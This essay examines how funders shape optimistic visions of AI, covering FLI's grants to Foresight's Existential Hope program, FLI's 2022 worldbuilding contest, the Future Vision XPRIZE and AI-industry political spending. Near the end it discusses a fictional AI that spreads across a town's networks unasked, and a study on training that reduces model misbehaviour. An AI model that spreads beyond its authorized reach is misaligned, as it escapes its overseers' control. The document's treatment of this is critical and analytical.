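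The connection may also come from a shared history. McCray records that in 2009 Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that people will merge with machines, announced Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center, where O'Neill's followers had once studied space colonies. Diamandis has belonged to the same Californian circles as Foresight for decades, so one would expect him to appear on its podcast eventually, even if they had no common plan for AI.

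Alliances can change. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) follows American community mediation, which began in the late 1970s as an alternative to slow, costly courts and relied on volunteers and local control. Mediators worked with the courts, and over the next quarter of a century their movement became more institutional and the courts gradually co-opted it, perhaps without any single act of cooperation looking like surrender. A sign of similar co-optation in the podcast would be a gradual decline in guests like Lanier and in questions about who should be able to say no.

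### Did safety advocates leave a gap?

A more forgiving account of how accelerationists came to dominate optimistic talk about AI is that people who worried about the technology stopped describing its benefits, and e/acc filled the gap. On this account, e/acc did not co-opt the optimistic message, because its earlier advocates had already abandoned it. Foresight comes close to this view on its own page, where it complains that much of today's attention goes to threats and bad outcomes. Dario Amodei has admitted that he and Anthropic said little about the benefits for years, and Noah Smith welcomed Andreessen's manifesto as a relief from a gloomy decade.

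The dates don't fit very well with the idea that e/acc filled a gap in hopeful writing about AI. Bostrom's letter from Utopia, Duettmann's website and FLI's worldbuilding contest all came before e/acc. Hopeful writing by people who also cared about risk was available, so at most it was too scarce or too little read. A count of what safety organisations published about AI's benefits before and after 2022 would help to settle how scarce it was.

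The *Science* editorial points to a different cause. A movement that defines itself against "doomers" and "decelerationists" depends more on its opponents making demands than on their failing to talk about cures. ChatGPT came out six months after e/acc began, and calls for a pause and for regulation followed. An investor who disliked those calls would have had a reason to support acceleration no matter how many hopeful stories FLI had commissioned. More hopeful visions from safety advocates should win over many accelerationists if the vacancy explanation is right, but few if this one is.

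The history of nanotechnology also counts against the vacancy explanation. Drexler and Foresight stayed active in the field and spent years describing its benefits, in a popular book, at conferences and before Congress, while also discussing its dangers. Their vision was the best known in the country when other people took over the name and got the funding.

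## Who funds hopeful-future programs and how money can shape their visions

People with better access to federal grants took over the name of Drexler's field, nanotechnology. Foresight's hopeful visions of AI have a more sympathetic funder in FLI, which publishes such visions itself. A critic who says that funders shape these visions has to show who paid and what the payment changed. Public records cover much of the funding but very little of its effect.

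### FLI's grants to Foresight

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has posted three grants to the Foresight Institute that name Existential Hope. Each grant has its own FLI page titled *Foresight Institute*. The first two pages are from 2023, the second of them posted in October, and the third is from 2026.

| Posted | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | $1,000,000 | Existential Hope, which gathers resources and coordinates a community of "future-positive" organisations |
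| 19 October 2023 | $290,000 | Existential Hope and the Tech Trees, Foresight's maps of the steps a technology still needs |
| 17 July 2026 | $485,000 | Expanding Existential Hope, to create "compelling, actionable visions" with more participation from around the world |

Together they total $1,775,000. FLI describes these as recommended amounts. Each date is the day the page went up, so FLI may have made the decision earlier.

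None of the summaries specifies what Foresight's visions should conclude. The grant agreements could contain stricter terms, but FLI seems to have taken much of the summaries' wording from Foresight. The July 2023 page credits Foresight with "the beneficial development of high-impact technology", almost the same phrase that Foresight Institute's *2022 Progress Update* (2022) had used nine months earlier. That page also gives Foresight's founding year as 1987, as Foresight did in its blurb for a podcast episode with two FLI staff members. The 2026 page gives 1986, the year Foresight uses now.

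The 2022 update also shows that the program was already running, with a new website, a newsletter and a podcast. Foresight as a whole had grown that year from three core employees to eight. FLI's money didn't create Existential Hope but probably made it bigger.

### Foresight's other donors

Foresight Institute has far more money than these grants suggest. It took in $9.6 million in 2024, including $4.5 million in donated cryptocurrency, according to its *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026). The accounts don't name any donors.

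They do show what donors wanted, because about 87% of donations by value came with restrictions on their use. At year-end, Foresight held roughly $2 million for an endowment for whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain in software), $1.4 million for AI safety, and smaller sums for its Feynman Prizes and its fellowship. It held nothing restricted to Existential Hope, so it had either spent FLI's 2023 grants by then or recorded them as unrestricted. Its largest expense was its AI safety program, at $1.5 million out of $3.7 million.

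Most of Foresight's donors seem to be paying for technical research, and FLI is a fairly small donor to the institute. FLI could still be the main donor to Existential Hope, whose budget is not listed separately in the accounts. Foresight's payroll in 2024 was about $840,000. A grant of $485,000 would cover much of the cost of a program run by a few of its staff, and they would notice if it stopped.

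Foresight Institute also offers donors some say in its work. In a late 2023 fundraising post, it told readers, "You decide which projects we can tackle together in 2024." According to its current donation page, *Fund the science and technology of the future*, people who give $30,000 can work with the core team on projects of their choosing, and a $25,000 sponsor of its annual conferences can help create a series of talks. Such offers are common among nonprofits, and the sponsorship concerns conferences rather than stories about 2045. But an AI company could buy the sponsorship, and the audience would then hear talks the company had helped plan.

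### Where FLI's money comes from

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Finances* page names two large donors. Elon Musk funded its first AI safety grant program in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin made what FLI calls a "major unconditional contribution" in 2021. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry also lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

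Buterin's gift was much larger than any of these. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a large amount of it as a publicity stunt, and he gave part of it to FLI. InfluenceWatch, a website about nonprofit funding, values the gift at $665.8 million. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* reports Buterin's account that he expected FLI to be able to sell only $10–25 million worth before the price collapsed, but that it sold about $500 million worth.

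The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still funds itself largely from its reserves. Its *Financial Statements* for 2025 record that 99% of its revenue came from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity on whose board FLI's executive director sits. Lightcone gave $45.2 million, and all other contributions came to $36,821. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a database of funders, lists a grant of $162.6 million that FLI made to set Lightcone up.

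FLI therefore has almost no outside donor to please. It refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build AGI, and it names the company of Musk, its first major donor, among those it would turn down. Jaan Tallinn, who has donated in the past, is one of its five directors. FLI states that no other donor influences its positions and that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

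In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI. He said it had pitched him a broad plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks but had since turned to large-scale political and cultural campaigning. He feared this could solve problems "in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". His criticism is better evidence of FLI's independence from him than the organisation's own assurance, because a donor who controlled FLI would have had no need to complain publicly.

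FLI's accounts don't support the simplest version of the funding charge, that AI companies pay nonprofits to write cheerful stories. Foresight's accounts can't settle it because they leave out the names. People on the other side of the argument make the reverse charge. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, blamed "propaganda money", mostly from effective altruists, for public fear of AI. FLI funds warnings as well as hopeful stories. A critic has to say which way the money pushes and how, not just that a donor is rich and has opinions.

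### Four ways money could change a vision

A donor can change which visions reach the public by **choosing whom to fund**, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose five writers think AI will go well if governments regulate it, and five think it will go well if governments leave it alone. If a donor pays four of the first group to write full-time for a year, all ten will still believe what they did before, but readers will mostly see visions that include a regulator. To detect this kind of influence, someone would have to compare the proposals a funder accepted with those it rejected. FLI's three grants to Foresight show only that FLI liked that nonprofit, as funders generally like the groups they fund.

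**Setting the rules** of a contest is more direct, because it limits what anyone can submit. It is also the easiest channel to study, since organisers have to publish the rules. To measure how much the rules changed the entries, researchers would need to compare them with entries written under other rules, preferably by similar people.

**Self-censorship** requires no action by the funder. A program director who hopes for another grant might drop an episode that mocks the funder's favourite policy without the funder ever knowing. The evidence would be in drafts, internal emails and the memories of former staff, or in a change of tone soon after a grant began or ended. Silence on a subject is weak evidence, because people leave things out for many reasons.

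Foresight doesn't appear to be toning down its language much to suit FLI. On its donation page, it promises that Existential Hope will "make the public case for accelerating beneficial science and safe AI". FLI wants a ban on superintelligence and probably wouldn't have chosen the word "accelerating". But the page is addressed to all of Foresight's donors, and some of them may like the word. If Foresight chose it to please them, that would be self-censorship in the other direction, or at least salesmanship. One could check by comparing the page with what Existential Hope's staff say to audiences who aren't being asked for money.

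Finally, a funder can **supply vocabulary**. Applicants repeat terms from a call for proposals in their applications and may keep using them in their work. If this happened, dated texts should show that the funder used a phrase first, that grantees adopted it after applying, and that similar groups that never applied used it less. Between FLI and Foresight, the visible borrowing runs from grantee to funder. FLI took "existential hope" from Duettmann in 2018, years before it posted a grant to her institute, and its grant pages repeat Foresight's description of itself.

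### The contest that required AGI

FLI's 2022 worldbuilding contest is the clearest case of a funder shaping hopeful visions, and FLI did it openly. The contest announcement required entrants to imagine a bright, peaceful 2045 in which AGI already exists, the United States, the European Union and China have kept a "steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium", and India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.

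These rules excluded quite a few futures:

- AGI never arrives, or people decide to put it off until after 2040.
- One country uses AI to dominate the others.
- AI improves itself so fast that by 2045 nothing about the world is recognisable.
- A global catastrophe happens, and people recover from it and build something better.
- AI arrives safely and most people wish it hadn't.

The fourth exclusion deserves more attention than it has received. People have often tightened the rules for a technology only after it hurt someone, and a writer might reasonably think a good future with AI will come about the same way. She could still include a small accident, but not a global one.

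The third drew most of the complaints. One commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and so thought no world could follow the rules and still be plausible, as the rules also required. Another worried that the stories would spread false assumptions. An organiser answered that FLI wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", and that it had kept the rest of the world fairly familiar to vary one thing at a time. He hoped to try more radical assumptions later. FLI also added a note saying that the rules were meant to focus entrants on how to avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in the balance of power.

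That is a respectable reason for a constraint, just as a teacher can assign an essay on how the Roman Republic could have survived without claiming that it was likely to. The rules were also looser than they looked, since "AGI" is a vague term. One commenter suggested applying it to whatever AI existed seven years before the really dramatic changes. But an outsider who reads the winning entries sees AGI in all of them without seeing the rule that required it, and could easily conclude that people who think hard about good futures expect them to contain AGI.

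FLI's ground rules required entrants to include AGI in their worlds, but its questions made it hard to describe AGI as simply a blessing. There were fourteen questions, and most answers were limited to 250 words. Entrants had to explain how their world controlled AGI and avoided an arms race, and whether wealth had become more or less equal and why. They also had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and say which human rights were less secure than in 2022.

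The prize money by itself can't have done much to change entrants' opinions about AI. First prize was $20,000, there were two second prizes of $10,000 each, and the rest were $2,000 or less. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Worldbuilding competition* page lists 144 teams with 352 members from 44 countries. Divided equally, the advertised $100,000 in prizes would have been about $700 a team, or less than $300 a person. Each entry required a 23-year timeline, two short stories, fourteen answers and a work of art or music. People entered because they liked the idea or wanted FLI's attention, and then wrote within the rules because otherwise they couldn't win.

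The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 20 finalists in its worldbuilding contest and invited public comments for a month before announcing the winners. A team from two Cambridge research centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), shared second prize. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes the task as developing "aspirational and optimistic worlds" in which AGI exists. In the team's world, people deal with a central AGI through friendly humanoid avatars that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and companions. CSER (2022) quotes the team's admission that this world "isn't perfect" and still has many problems. When FLI made a podcast about this world, it added a notice that it did not endorse the ideas.

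These researchers worked at a centre that studies how humanity might end, and they spent part of a spring inventing a benign AGI therapist. The contest therefore produced a hopeful vision of AGI that probably wouldn't exist otherwise. This doesn't mean that FLI changed the researchers' views, and the disclaimer suggests that FLI didn't share all of them. Another finalist, who described his entry in the comments, followed the same rules but imagined better tools for governance and collective decisions, which put people in a stronger position to manage AI. So the rules required entrants to include AGI but let them decide what made the future good.

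Someone could measure the effect of the AGI rule by rerunning the contest with teams randomly assigned to either the 2022 rules or the same rules without the line about AGI. The rule hardly mattered if nine in ten teams without it still put AGI in their worlds, but it accounted for most of the AGI if only three in ten did. Foresight's 2026 contest, which didn't require AGI, offers a rough comparison, but its entrants had seen four more years of AI progress.

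A funder can also leave the answer open. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for the six best essays on how likely AGI is by 2043 and how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. Entrants could answer 1% or 99% to either question. Open Philanthropy wanted to test its beliefs, while FLI wanted material for hopeful stories, so FLI could hardly have copied the format exactly. But it could have let entrants choose whether their world had AGI and asked them to defend the choice.

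### When the funder wants less AI

A donor's influence needn't favour AI companies. Since 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has called for an AI pause and a ban on superintelligence. In March 2026 it signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside trade unions, religious groups and the campaign group Pause AI, and its website now opens with "Fighting for a human future." A grantee who wanted to please FLI today would put more limits on AI into her stories, and might leave out AGI entirely.

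In 2022 Aguirre helped run a contest in which every world had to contain AGI. Keep The Future Human, the website for his essay against building AGI, now runs a *Creative Contest* of about the same size. It offers more than $100,000 for videos and other digital media that engage with the essay's key ideas, help them reach more people and motivate action.

The later contest gives its organisers more control over the message than the 2022 contest did. The 2022 rules fixed a setting and let entrants argue almost anything within it, while the later contest pays people to spread a particular argument. It is also more openly advocacy, and nobody will mistake its results for a survey of what people hope for. But a critic who objected to the first contest because money was shaping the visions, and not because the visions included AGI, should object at least as much to the second, even if she agrees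 with Aguirre.

FLI's change of emphasis also gives a small test of how closely it directs Foresight. FLI's opposition to superintelligence was public by July 2026, but it gave Foresight a grant that month even though Foresight hadn't adopted its position. The grant's stated purpose doesn't mention limits, tools or a ban. Either FLI thinks a wide range of hopeful visions is useful, or it doesn't consider $485,000 enough to worry about. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than three times the total of its three Existential Hope grants.

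### From Buterin to a d/acc scenario

Buterin made a very large donation to FLI, and FLI gave Foresight money for Existential Hope. In 2025 Foresight published *AI Pathways*, and one of its two scenarios follows Buterin's d/acc. These connections are suggestive, but they don't prove that his donation shaped the scenario.

Buterin made his gift to FLI in 2021 and published the d/acc essay in November 2023, so he can't have given the money to promote a term he hadn't yet introduced. The gift was also unconditional, and FLI spent it in ways he disliked, so he is unlikely to have steered one of FLI's grantees through it.

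Foresight had similar interests before this. Its *2022 Progress Update* describes a workshop on cryptography, security and AI, with speakers from the blockchain projects Filecoin and Worldcoin. It also announces a plan to mark each technology's possible dangers, and ways to reduce them, on Foresight's Tech Trees. Foresight called this "differential technology", the older name for speeding up protective inventions ahead of dangerous ones. Given these interests, Foresight would probably have noticed d/acc without being paid to.

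Foresight also consulted Buterin about the scenario, so it could have gotten his ideas that way. People who write about d/acc generally read or talk to him, regardless of who pays them.

Some invented numbers show how little the chain adds. Suppose a critic starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the money influenced Foresight's choice of scenarios. Suppose Foresight would have written a d/acc scenario with a probability of 0.9 if the money had influenced it and 0.6 if not. After learning that Foresight did write one, she should raise her estimate to

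(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

That is a small increase. For a large one, she would need evidence that would be surprising if donors had no influence, such as a grant agreement in which the funder asks for d/acc by name, or an early draft showing that the second scenario was about something else before a donor read it.

The other scenario in *AI Pathways*, Tool AI, deserves more suspicion. It closely resembles what Aguirre recommends, and he helped to found the organisation that made the grants, with no intermediary between funder and grantee. But Foresight consulted him openly too, and then declined to endorse the scenario, which would be odd if it were trying to please a funder. Foresight also has not named the people who gave it $4.5 million in cryptocurrency in 2024, some of whom may care a great deal about decentralised technology. If it published their names, critics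 could check whether any of them had a part in the scenarios, and Foresight might well look better than it does now.

### What money has done to research

Researchers have studied how funding affects medical research far more carefully than how it affects hopeful visions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. The manufacturers' studies had favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. If half of the studies with other funding favoured a drug, roughly two-thirds of the manufacturers' studies would.

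The sponsored studies were no less rigorous by the usual measures, and they did somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. So the bias must come from somewhere else. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's, or choose an outcome on which it expects to do well, and then conduct the rest of the study honestly. FLI's ground rules resemble that choice of comparison because they determined much of the result before any entrant began to write.

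Tobacco is the extreme case. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. We can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference arose because the industry changed its authors' minds and how much because it found the few who already agreed with it. Either way, readers got a distorted picture of the danger.

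In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that just over half of those whose funding they could identify had taken money from large technology companies. They argue that such funding gives companies a responsible image and can influence which questions academics ask, including questions about the ethics of AI. Their count doesn't show whether the money affected the scientists' work. Testing that would require comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, as Barnes and Bero did for smoking.

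These percentages can't be applied to a story contest. Researchers can tell when a sponsored drug study is too favourable because they can check whether the drug lowers blood pressure, but there is no correct amount of hope in a story about 2045 to measure an entry against. The sponsors also differ, since a drug company earns money when a trial succeeds, whereas FLI sells nothing, refuses AI companies' money and campaigns against their main product. The medical research supports a more limited expectation, that funders affect results mostly through the people they pick and the questions they set, and that this can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. This applies to a nonprofit with strong beliefs as well as to a company with a product, though the size of the effect is unknown.

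### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for funders' influence. Most of what outsiders know about the money behind Existential Hope comes from the grant pages of FLI, which funds the program. Foresight could list the program's donors each year, with the amounts and any conditions, and name the main funder on each scenario. For donors who want privacy, it could give a general description, such as "the founder of a cryptocurrency company".

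Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the bias, and it can make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. The advisers may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate, and the guessers didn't correct for the exaggeration nearly enough. Readers of a scenario would find it even harder to correct for a funder's influence, since they can't tell from the funder's name what the writers would have produced without the grant.

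Mixed funding deals with self-censorship more directly. If a program costs $600,000 a year and one donor gives $485,000, annoying that donor could close the program. If five donors give $120,000 each, losing one would hurt, but the program could survive it. This only works if the donors have different opinions, because five people who all made their fortunes in cryptocurrency might object to the same episode.

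A large unconditional gift also protects an organisation from its donors and everyone else, as FLI's history shows. After 2021, FLI could change direction without persuading any new donor that the change was wise, and Buterin could only write a post about it. A five-year grant that can't be withdrawn would be a reasonable compromise for a program like Existential Hope, because the staff could speak freely for most of that time but would still have to justify themselves at the end.

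The usual suggestion for contests is an independent jury. Foresight's Meme Prize, which pays for hopeful memes and videos about technology, attracted nearly 400 entries in 2025. Its judges included Jason Crawford and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is well known for arguing that life has been getting better. The judges are independent of Foresight's donors as far as anyone knows, but they were likely to enjoy the same kind of entry, so a useful jury would include someone who dislikes most hopeful memes about AI.

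Even a jury like that can only choose among the entries it receives. In 2022 the most important decision was the rule that AGI had to exist, which FLI set before judging began. An organiser who wants the jury to have real influence should let it review the rules before the contest opens and remove any that decide the answer in advance. The organiser should also publish every eligible entry. With all 144 worlds from 2022, a researcher could count how many credited a regulator and how many credited the AI, then check whether the judges had preferred one kind.

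## Optimism campaigns paid for by AI companies and investors

FLI, which does not sell AI, offered $100,000 in prizes for its 2022 worldbuilding contest. In March 2026, a film competition for hopeful futures opened with $3.5 million and with Google, one of the largest AI developers, as a partner. Investors and AI executives have also been paying for advertisements in favour of data centres and for election campaigns against state AI laws. A critic who calls Foresight's visions public relations needs to compare them with something, and these campaigns are the obvious choice.

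### The Future Vision XPRIZE

Peter Diamandis, a guest on Foresight's podcast that June, launched XPRIZE in 1994 to offer large prizes for technical feats, beginning with $10 million for a private flight to space. The Future Vision XPRIZE is the foundation's first prize for storytelling. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, reports that Diamandis is tired of films like *Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. He asks why people would want to live in the future if they see no other picture of it. He wants more stories like *Star Trek*, in which people and technology work together.

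XPRIZE's launch announcement, *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, asked for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future". Entrants had until 15 August to submit a three-minute film or trailer and a written treatment of up to 12 pages. They could use actors, animation, AI or a mixture. According to a third-party listing, Internshala's *Sci-Fi film competition*, characters could face intense danger as long as "humanity ultimately figures it out".

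The organisers prescribed the ending and required some technology, but it didn't have to be AI, so a film about fusion power would have qualified. Fortune went further than the brief, saying in its headline that the money would go to filmmakers who portray "AI as the hero".

Several companies and donors had a part in the competition:

| Party | Part in the competition |
|---|---|
| Google | Creative technology partner, and a partner in making the winner's feature film |
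| Range Media Partners, a talent management company | Production partner for the feature film |
| Salesforce, a business software company | Presenting sponsor, whose Slack service hosted the entrants' discussions |
| ARK Invest, an investment firm, and Xsolla, a games payment company | Sponsors |
| Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency network Stellar | Donor |
| Republic Film, an investment platform | Sells the public a stake in the film |

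The launch announcement also thanked Rod Roddenberry, the son of *Star Trek*'s creator; Cathie Wood, who runs ARK Invest; and members of the Abundance360 community. It didn't say how much anyone gave.

The winner would get $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million towards a feature film. XPRIZE called the larger sum production funding, and the page for the award event called it a grant. By the time of the award it had become an equity investment, according to *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026). An equity investor owns part of the film and shares in any profit, and so has a reason to care about ticket sales as well as the public's view of technology. These aims may conflict, since audiences have paid to see many films about killer robots.

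### Who chose the winner

XPRIZE (2026) named four judges in August: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the novelist Neal Stephenson, Roddenberry, and Mira Lane, Google's vice president for technology and society. Mega lists a fifth, John Zissimos, the chief brand officer of Salesforce. Diamandis was not a judge, but two of the five worked for companies involved in the prize, and Roddenberry was one of its philanthropic supporters.

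The jury probably had less influence than its membership suggests, because it saw only five of the more than 2,500 entries. Particle.news' summary *XPRIZE Opens $3.5 Million Future Vision Prize for Optimistic Sci‑Fi on Screen* reported at the launch that Range would help screen the entries and select the five finalists. If Range did, the company that would help produce the winning film also helped decide which films could win, and it had good reason to prefer a story it could sell.

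People complained during the competition about the judging and the content of some videos. XPRIZE responded in a note under its launch announcement, saying that a partner was managing the review and that XPRIZE itself had "not been directly involved in judging to date". XPRIZE removed some videos from its YouTube playlist as inconsistent with its values and promised to take an active part in the final phases. The note doesn't describe the videos or the objections to the judging, so outsiders can't tell whether the complaints had anything to do with the sponsors.

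### *The Gifted*

On 25 September the jury gave the grand prize to *The Gifted*, a trailer that a filmmaker who goes by Jeff Synthesized developed alone with AI tools. That fit what Diamandis had said in March, that he didn't want films that AI wrote and made with no "human in the loop". In the trailer, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, voice and diary, and the AI he makes begins to affect the world in ways nobody expected. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, gives a gentler description, in which something emerges across the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community".

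This is a strange story for optimists to reward. A child builds an AI that spreads through a town's computer networks without anyone in either synopsis deciding to let it. A safety researcher would call that a loss of control. The story turns out well because the AI happens to be kind, apparently because the boy loved his mother. FLI asked every entrant in its 2022 contest how their world kept its AI safe and controlled, and the summary's explanation, "love and code", would have been a weak answer.

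A trailer has only three minutes, and the feature film may include adults who ask what is running on the town's network. Mega lists four other finalists that won $100,000 each, including *Slingshot* and *Nobody Dies on Mars*, and any of them may have handled the question better. But *The Gifted* also won the $50,000 audience award, which was decided by public vote.

The Future Vision XPRIZE advertises Google's products regardless of what the films contain. In its call for entries, Google asked for "an optimistic, technology-forward future" and recommended its own video generator, Flow. After the award, it posted the trailer on its blog in *Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted* (2026). A bleak film made with the same tools would have shown equally well that one person can now make a convincing trailer.

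### The award event

The organisers presented the prize at Moonshots Live, a one-day event in Los Angeles for 1,500 people that they billed as the "Oscars for Optimists". Moonshots' *An invitation from befores & afters* lists the event's backers, who include Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. Horowitz's backing doesn't establish a link between accelerationists and hopeful films, because the event had other purposes and the published lists of sponsors and donors don't show that he paid for the film prize.

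One of those other purposes was a second competition, the Build with Gemini XPRIZE, named after Google's AI system. It offered $2 million to people who could build a real AI business in 90 days. Its judges included the product lead of Google's AI Studio and Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril. The audience that came for the hopeful films also watched pitches for AI companies that day. According to the invitation, the room also held "investors writing checks into AI this quarter".

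The invitation defines optimism as "the belief that problems are solvable, paired with the willingness to go solve them." This is close to Jason Crawford's solutionism, and both would include a person who wants to solve the problem of dangerous AI by not building it, even though that person might not fit in at the event.

### The case for happier films

Diamandis defends the prize mainly by arguing that dystopias dominate the screen. He challenged his interviewer to name one positive film about technology, though he had already named *Star Trek*, a positive example that has lasted for decades. Sampling films with AI characters from each decade and counting how many end well could settle the question, but he offered no such count.

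Even if Diamandis is right about the films, it doesn't follow that they explain why people dislike AI. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from August in which a record 61% of American adults opposed new data centres near their homes, up sharply since March. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't have caused that rise. Diamandis was talking about the future in general, not about data centres, but sponsors who hope a film will reduce this kind of opposition may be disappointed.

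The other defence is that films and stories serve as training data. AI systems learn from what people have written, including many stories about murderous computers, and may learn to behave like those computers. Foresight used a version of this claim as the headline for Diamandis's podcast episode.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave older versions of Claude extra training and tested their behaviour. Training on stories about AIs that behave well reduced misbehaviour, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on that test but not on separate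 audits, so the models seem to have learned something more general from the broader material.

This supports the idea that good examples help, but it doesn't establish the podcast headline's claim that gloomy films caused the damage. The researchers also deliberately trained the models on material they had chosen, whereas a released film would be a tiny part of what any system learns from. A company that wanted more stories about well-behaved AI could write them, or have an AI write them, for far less than $2.5 million.

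The defence also rests on a confusion between two kinds of happy story. A developer wants examples of an AI that behaves well, for instance by asking permission and accepting correction. The XPRIZE brief calls for a future that turns out well, but its AI may behave in ways no developer would want a real system to copy. *The Gifted* seems to be an example, since its AI spreads across a town's networks unasked. If the training-data theory is right, a grim film in which an AI refuses a general's order to fire might be better for the next generation of models than the film that won.

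### Selling data centres

Build American AI is a political nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, Curi (2026) reported in August that the nonprofit had about $50 million in cash and would start a data center campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, using advertising, local organising, research and publicity. It planned to expand as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027. The nonprofit hasn't disclosed how much of the $50 million it is spending on advertisements.

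*The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) quotes a post from the campaign that says "Data centers are not evil" and adds that they provide jobs and make it possible to read the post. This is a modest vision compared with those that promise cured diseases or settled galaxies. The group behind the campaign doesn't have to name its donors, but Wilkins lists Marc Andreessen, Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, among its backers. All three are likely to gain if the data centers are built.

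The group's advocacy is conditional, though, and its condition is clearer than most in existential-hope groups' slogans. It holds up Texas as a model because the governor, Greg Abbott, wants companies to pay their own infrastructure costs. It says that construction "must benefit communities first". "Benefit" is vague, but a resident can check whether a company paid for its own power lines, and it is clear who has to act. Abbott had also paused new grid connections until an audit was complete, but the group praised him for wanting companies to pay, not for the pause.

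The condition covers the cost of running the data centre but not its use, so a developer could pay every electricity bill on time and still train a system there that nobody can control. The group also makes little allowance for a town that doesn't want a data centre on any terms. In a statement that Wilkins quotes, it blames "the loudest and most extreme voices", a description that doesn't fit 61% of adults.

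In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is a very bad result for the industry, but it doesn't measure the effect of the advertisements, which had been running for about two months in a few states. Opposition might have been even higher without them, or they might have increased it by reminding people of their annoyance. Only a comparison of similar places with and without the campaign could show which is true.

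### Buying elections without mentioning AI

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. By January, Andreessen and Horowitz had each given it $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), and they later doubled that. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) put the group's total at more than $100 million and the number of races it was involved in at nearly 30.

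AI money also paid for the other side. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, $20 million to a related nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Aim | Light regulation under one national rulebook | Tighter regulation |
| Race of Alex Bores, co-author of New York's AI safety law | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

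Anthropic said it gave its $20 million because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. Molly White, a researcher who tracks this spending, told WYSU that the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. She may be right, but the split still makes it hard to argue that money from AI companies always pushes towards fewer rules.

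These campaigns contain little hopeful vision of the future. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI groups running advertisements that don't mention AI. When Fox News asked about Leading the Future's strategy, one of its strategists talked about "pro-innovation candidates" and a national framework. The people with the most money to spend on keeping politics favorable to AI apparently didn't think that depicting abundance in 2045 was the way to do it. This is weak evidence against the claim that hopeful visions work as promotion, since election advertisements tend to be about whatever local voters already care about, and a film may persuade people over a longer period than an election campaign allows.

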